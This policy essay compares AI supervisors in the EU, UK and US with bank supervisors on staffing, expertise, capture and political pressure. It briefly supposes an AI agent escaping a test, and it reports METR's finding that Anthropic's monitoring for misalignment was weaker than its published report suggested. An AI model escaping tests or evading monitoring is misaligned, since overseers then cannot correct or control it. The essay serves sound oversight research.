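The Digital Markets Act probably leaves the least to negotiation, because the law itself sets both its thresholds and its main duties. The bank formula is stricter about who is on the list, but bank supervisors do their daily work in the kind of private relationship that worried Beim. The AI Act is almost the opposite of what one would want for preventing capture. Its threshold is clear, but the company gives the first answer to the most important question, which is how much danger is acceptable.

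Fixed rules also have drawbacks. Banks shrink their balance sheets for a day to lower their systemic-importance scores. Developers can reach a given capability with less and less compute, and a fixed list of safety tests could be out of date within months. Adding AI services to the Digital Markets Act would take years. Private talks are often faster. If an agent escapes from a test, an official can ask the developer to disconnect similar agents that day, while the Commission may need six months to specify a duty under the Act.

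A supervisor could keep most of that speed if it were free to tighten a developer's duties at once and in private but had to publish its reasons before relaxing them. Banking already has a version of this rule, since a bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it. If publishing the reasons would reveal a security flaw, the supervisor could keep the stricter duty until the developer had fixed the flaw.

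## Whether supervisors have the expertise and the independence from governments

A supervisor can fail even if no company has captured it. Its staff may be unable to check what a developer tells them, or politicians may decide the outcome for them. More money helps with the first problem but not the second, because it doesn't stop a president from giving the agency orders and it makes the agency better able to carry them out.

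### Seven people per developer

The AI Office has strong legal powers over general-purpose models but few people to use them. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Agence Europe reported that an earlier Commission count was slightly higher and that most of the staff had technical backgrounds. Even if all 36 worked only on the five leading developers, each developer would get about seven, and the unit also has to deal with Mistral and the Chinese laboratories.

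Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff across this unit and the one responsible for regulation and compliance. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027, bringing the total to roughly 111. That is still well short of the 160 people that the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, says the supervision of general-purpose models will need by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for tougher enforcement, so it has a reason to aim high. But its estimate covers only general-purpose models, while the compliance unit probably spends some of its time on other parts of the AI Act.

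The EU AI Office has been short of money from the start. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares its initial €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain gave its AI Security Institute. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission had not expected extra funding for the office in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. A large increase may therefore have to wait for the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

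The office also has trouble hiring. It has attracted good researchers, including one from Google and one from the British institute, but it generally has to hire EU citizens, which rules out many of the world's few experts. Transformer found that in 2025 the office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Hiring outside evaluators would be only a partial solution because, as Christoph notes, few people outside the companies are qualified to test frontier models.

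### Testers without powers

Britain, by contrast, has more testing staff but less legal power. According to an undated opinion article in European Business Review, its institute had over 150 staff working on advanced AI, five times the EU's capacity, but Britain had no law to implement. British testers who find a dangerous flaw can therefore only ask the developer to fix it. EU officials could order a recall but, with fewer staff, may never find the flaw. Sharing test results between the two would be cheaper than building an equivalent institute for the EU.

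The American equivalent, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is small and cannot order a developer to do anything either. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring the centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under this plan the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on the centre having the capacity to finish its evaluations on time.

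Suppose a proper evaluation takes one team six weeks, and five developers each release four models a year. Evaluating all 20 models would take the centre 120 team-weeks, or three teams working 40 weeks each. A single team would finish about seven evaluations, and the other thirteen models would go on sale without being evaluated. Developers would also have little reason to help the centre work faster.

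More staff would not solve everything, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Under OpenAI's plan, the centre would develop these methods with the companies. Khan replies that the government already has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. In Khan's view, it lacks access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' talent, but it could acquire these and do the work itself.

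ARI wants federal examiners to have dedicated funding, possibly with the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. Even if private evaluators later took over much of the work, the government would still do a share of the examinations in every field. This is sensible because officials who stop running tests soon lose the ability to judge other people's tests.

Bank supervisors work on a different scale. In 2012, *The New York Times* reported that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency worked inside JPMorgan Chase.

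| Supervisor | Staff | Date of figure | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, safety unit | 36 | July 2026 | The most advanced models on sale in the EU |
| AI Office, safety and compliance units | 71 | 2026 | Those models, plus wider enforcement of the AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 150 | About 2024 | Research and voluntary testing |
| Two US regulators at JPMorgan Chase | About 110 | 2012 | One bank |

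A giant bank has many more employees and branches than an AI developer, so the comparison exaggerates the shortage. A large staff also doesn't guarantee adequate supervision, since none of those 110 people worked in the JPMorgan unit whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year.

### What the examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published an official review of the failure seven weeks later.

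The examiners missed some of the danger but saw much of it. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have made the bank improve its risk management, and the bank failed before they finished.

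Barr gave several reasons for the delay. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff had shrunk by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Supervisors also said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no written policy required it. Barr was judging his own agency, and he partly blamed the approach of his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the criticism, so his explanation is easier to dispute than the dates.

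An AI supervisor needs a rule for what happens while it is still deciding. Silicon Valley Bank could carry on as before during those seven months. ARI would reverse this for dangerous models. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, further development or release would stop until they settled it. Developers would lose time whenever an examiner was wrong, but they would also have a reason to answer questions quickly.

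### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that covered misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had convinced it. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. METR was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

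After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who relied on the published report would therefore have been too optimistic about monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

This is good evidence for giving supervisors the power to demand unpublished material, which the AI Office has and METR does not. But METR specialises in this work, had seen more than the public, and still could not rule out a higher risk. A legal right to demand material would not have given it a better test. A government official in the same position would have had to decide whether to let the model stay on sale despite that uncertainty.

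### Pressure from Washington

The European Commission enforces the EU's digital laws and also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the designated companies are based. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, he said, discriminated against American companies. The Commission then held back a fine on Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner objected, according to Reuters. It announced the €2.95 billion fine within days. In December the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

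The short delay of the Google fine is the clearest visible effect on a decision. The Commission has since continued to act against large technology companies. In June 2026 it moved against Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, which risked angering Washington, according to Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in a single week that July. In the autumn Virkkunen acknowledged American opposition to international AI rules but said the EU would keep enforcing its own, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

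Pressure may have more effect on decisions that the Commission has not yet made. It missed its planned November date for designating the two clouds, but routine legal work could explain the delay just as well as pressure from Washington could. Uuk also summarises a *New York Times* investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that the Commission's leaders were undecided about tightening AI regulation and worried about the economic and geopolitical consequences of acting alone.

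European companies have also lobbied for lighter rules, so any loosening cannot be attributed to American pressure alone. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complains that enforcement of the AI Act falls short of what he wants, but he blames the Commission's working methods. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the Commission is slow or intimidated. The Commission could make this clearer by publishing a timetable for each case and explaining any missed dates.

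### The White House and new models

American developers face more direct political control at home. In early June 2026 the White House issued an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Khan describes the order's approach as voluntary preclearance, in which developers can choose whether to submit a model to the government before release.

In practice the government may have gone further. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that in June the administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme, and by August it described the administration as "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria.

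Two cases in one month are weak evidence for "regularly", and ARI is using them to argue for its own proposal for a federal law. Khan's independent account supports the claim that a voluntary review exists, but not the claim that it has often stopped a release. Still, a company that wants government contracts or favourable export decisions may treat a White House request much like an order.

The administration could have had good reasons in both cases. A model's skill at hacking might justify a delay, and officials might be unable to explain why without revealing a weakness. But without published criteria, a developer cannot tell whether officials object to a dangerous capability or to something its chief executive said, and the public doesn't know whether a model that went on sale met any standard.

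The body that would normally supply the technical evidence has become less independent. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*). In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

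Critics cited no altered finding in these reports. They fear that the centre could soften its conclusions on cyberattacks or biological weapons to suit the industry, according to Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026). Because the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would struggle to notice if it did.

### Safety powers turned to other uses

Most proposals for supervising AI treat the government only as the solution, but Mehta also treats it as a possible threat. A coordinator that received every laboratory's reports on dangerous capabilities could use them to spy on what the laboratories were building. It could also press a developer to cooperate with intelligence services, require a hidden way into its models, or punish a company that had fallen out of political favour.

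Starting with a voluntary scheme does not remove the danger, because laboratories might agree to send reports to a government they trusted, and a later government could make the scheme compulsory and use it differently. Mehta cites the Trump administration's reversal of earlier AI policy and its reshaping of the federal safety institute. Those changes are evidence that a government's aims can shift quickly, but weaker evidence that it will coerce anyone. ARI's claim that officials blocked releases without stating their criteria is closer to evidence of coercion.

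Mehta proposes several protections, most of which have a cost:

| Protection | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Penalties for using safety reports for anything else | The government would have to prosecute its own officials |
| Data minimisation | Reports leave out model weights, user data and trade secrets | Officials may need some of this to check a company's claims |
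| Oversight board | Laboratories and civil society get seats, and the board publishes how officials use the data | Companies gain another way to influence their supervisor |
| Judicial review | A laboratory can challenge its designation or an emergency measure | Courts are slow, and judges may defer on national security |
| Sunset clause | The powers expire unless the legislature renews them | Opponents only have to block a vote |

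The conflict over data is partly avoidable. Officials could test a model on the developer's own computers and keep only the results. They would learn whether the model could help with a cyberattack but would have no copy of it to hand to an intelligence service.

Fast judicial review is probably the most useful protection against retaliation. ARI would let only senior officials in named posts issue an emergency order. They would need substantial evidence of ongoing or imminent severe harm to extend the order beyond 72 hours, and it would lapse if the court took too long to rule. A government with a real emergency should be able to meet that standard, but one that wanted to punish a critic would have to invent evidence and defend it before a judge.

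ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is a long time in AI, and a president could misuse the powers for two full terms before the first deadline. A shorter limit would give Congress more control, but it would also let companies delay costly changes in the hope that the law would soon expire.

### Independence from voters

Voters cannot easily correct a supervisor that politicians have no power to direct. If its officials blocked a model that could speed up medical research, or allowed one that destroyed thousands of jobs, the public might have nobody to vote out. Voss can criticise the Commission over the AI Act partly because the Commission answers to the parliament he sits in.

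The usual compromise is the central bank model, in which elected politicians set the goal and independent officials decide how to reach it. Anyone can check whether inflation meets a 2% target. No legislature has set a comparable figure for the acceptable chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. Until one does, an independent AI supervisor would have to decide how much danger the public should accept as well as how to limit it, and technical expertise alone cannot settle how much is acceptable.

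Khan adds that a body free to update its own standards is constantly open to influence from whoever knows the most, usually a developer. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain their decision. This process gives the public some say but takes months. A supervisor could use it for general standards and a faster process, involving a judge, for a model that is dangerous now.

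Canada's rule for overruling its central bank could also work for an AI supervisor. If the finance minister and the bank's governor cannot agree on monetary policy, the minister can overrule the governor, but only through a specific written directive that the government must publish. No minister has ever used this power. Under a similar rule, a president could still reverse the supervisor's decision to approve or block a model, but would have to sign the reversal and give reasons.

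The rule would do little about informal pressure, such as a request that staff report to a White House office. A director with a fixed term, whom the president could not dismiss over an unwelcome finding, could more easily refuse. She would also be harder to remove if she did the job badly.
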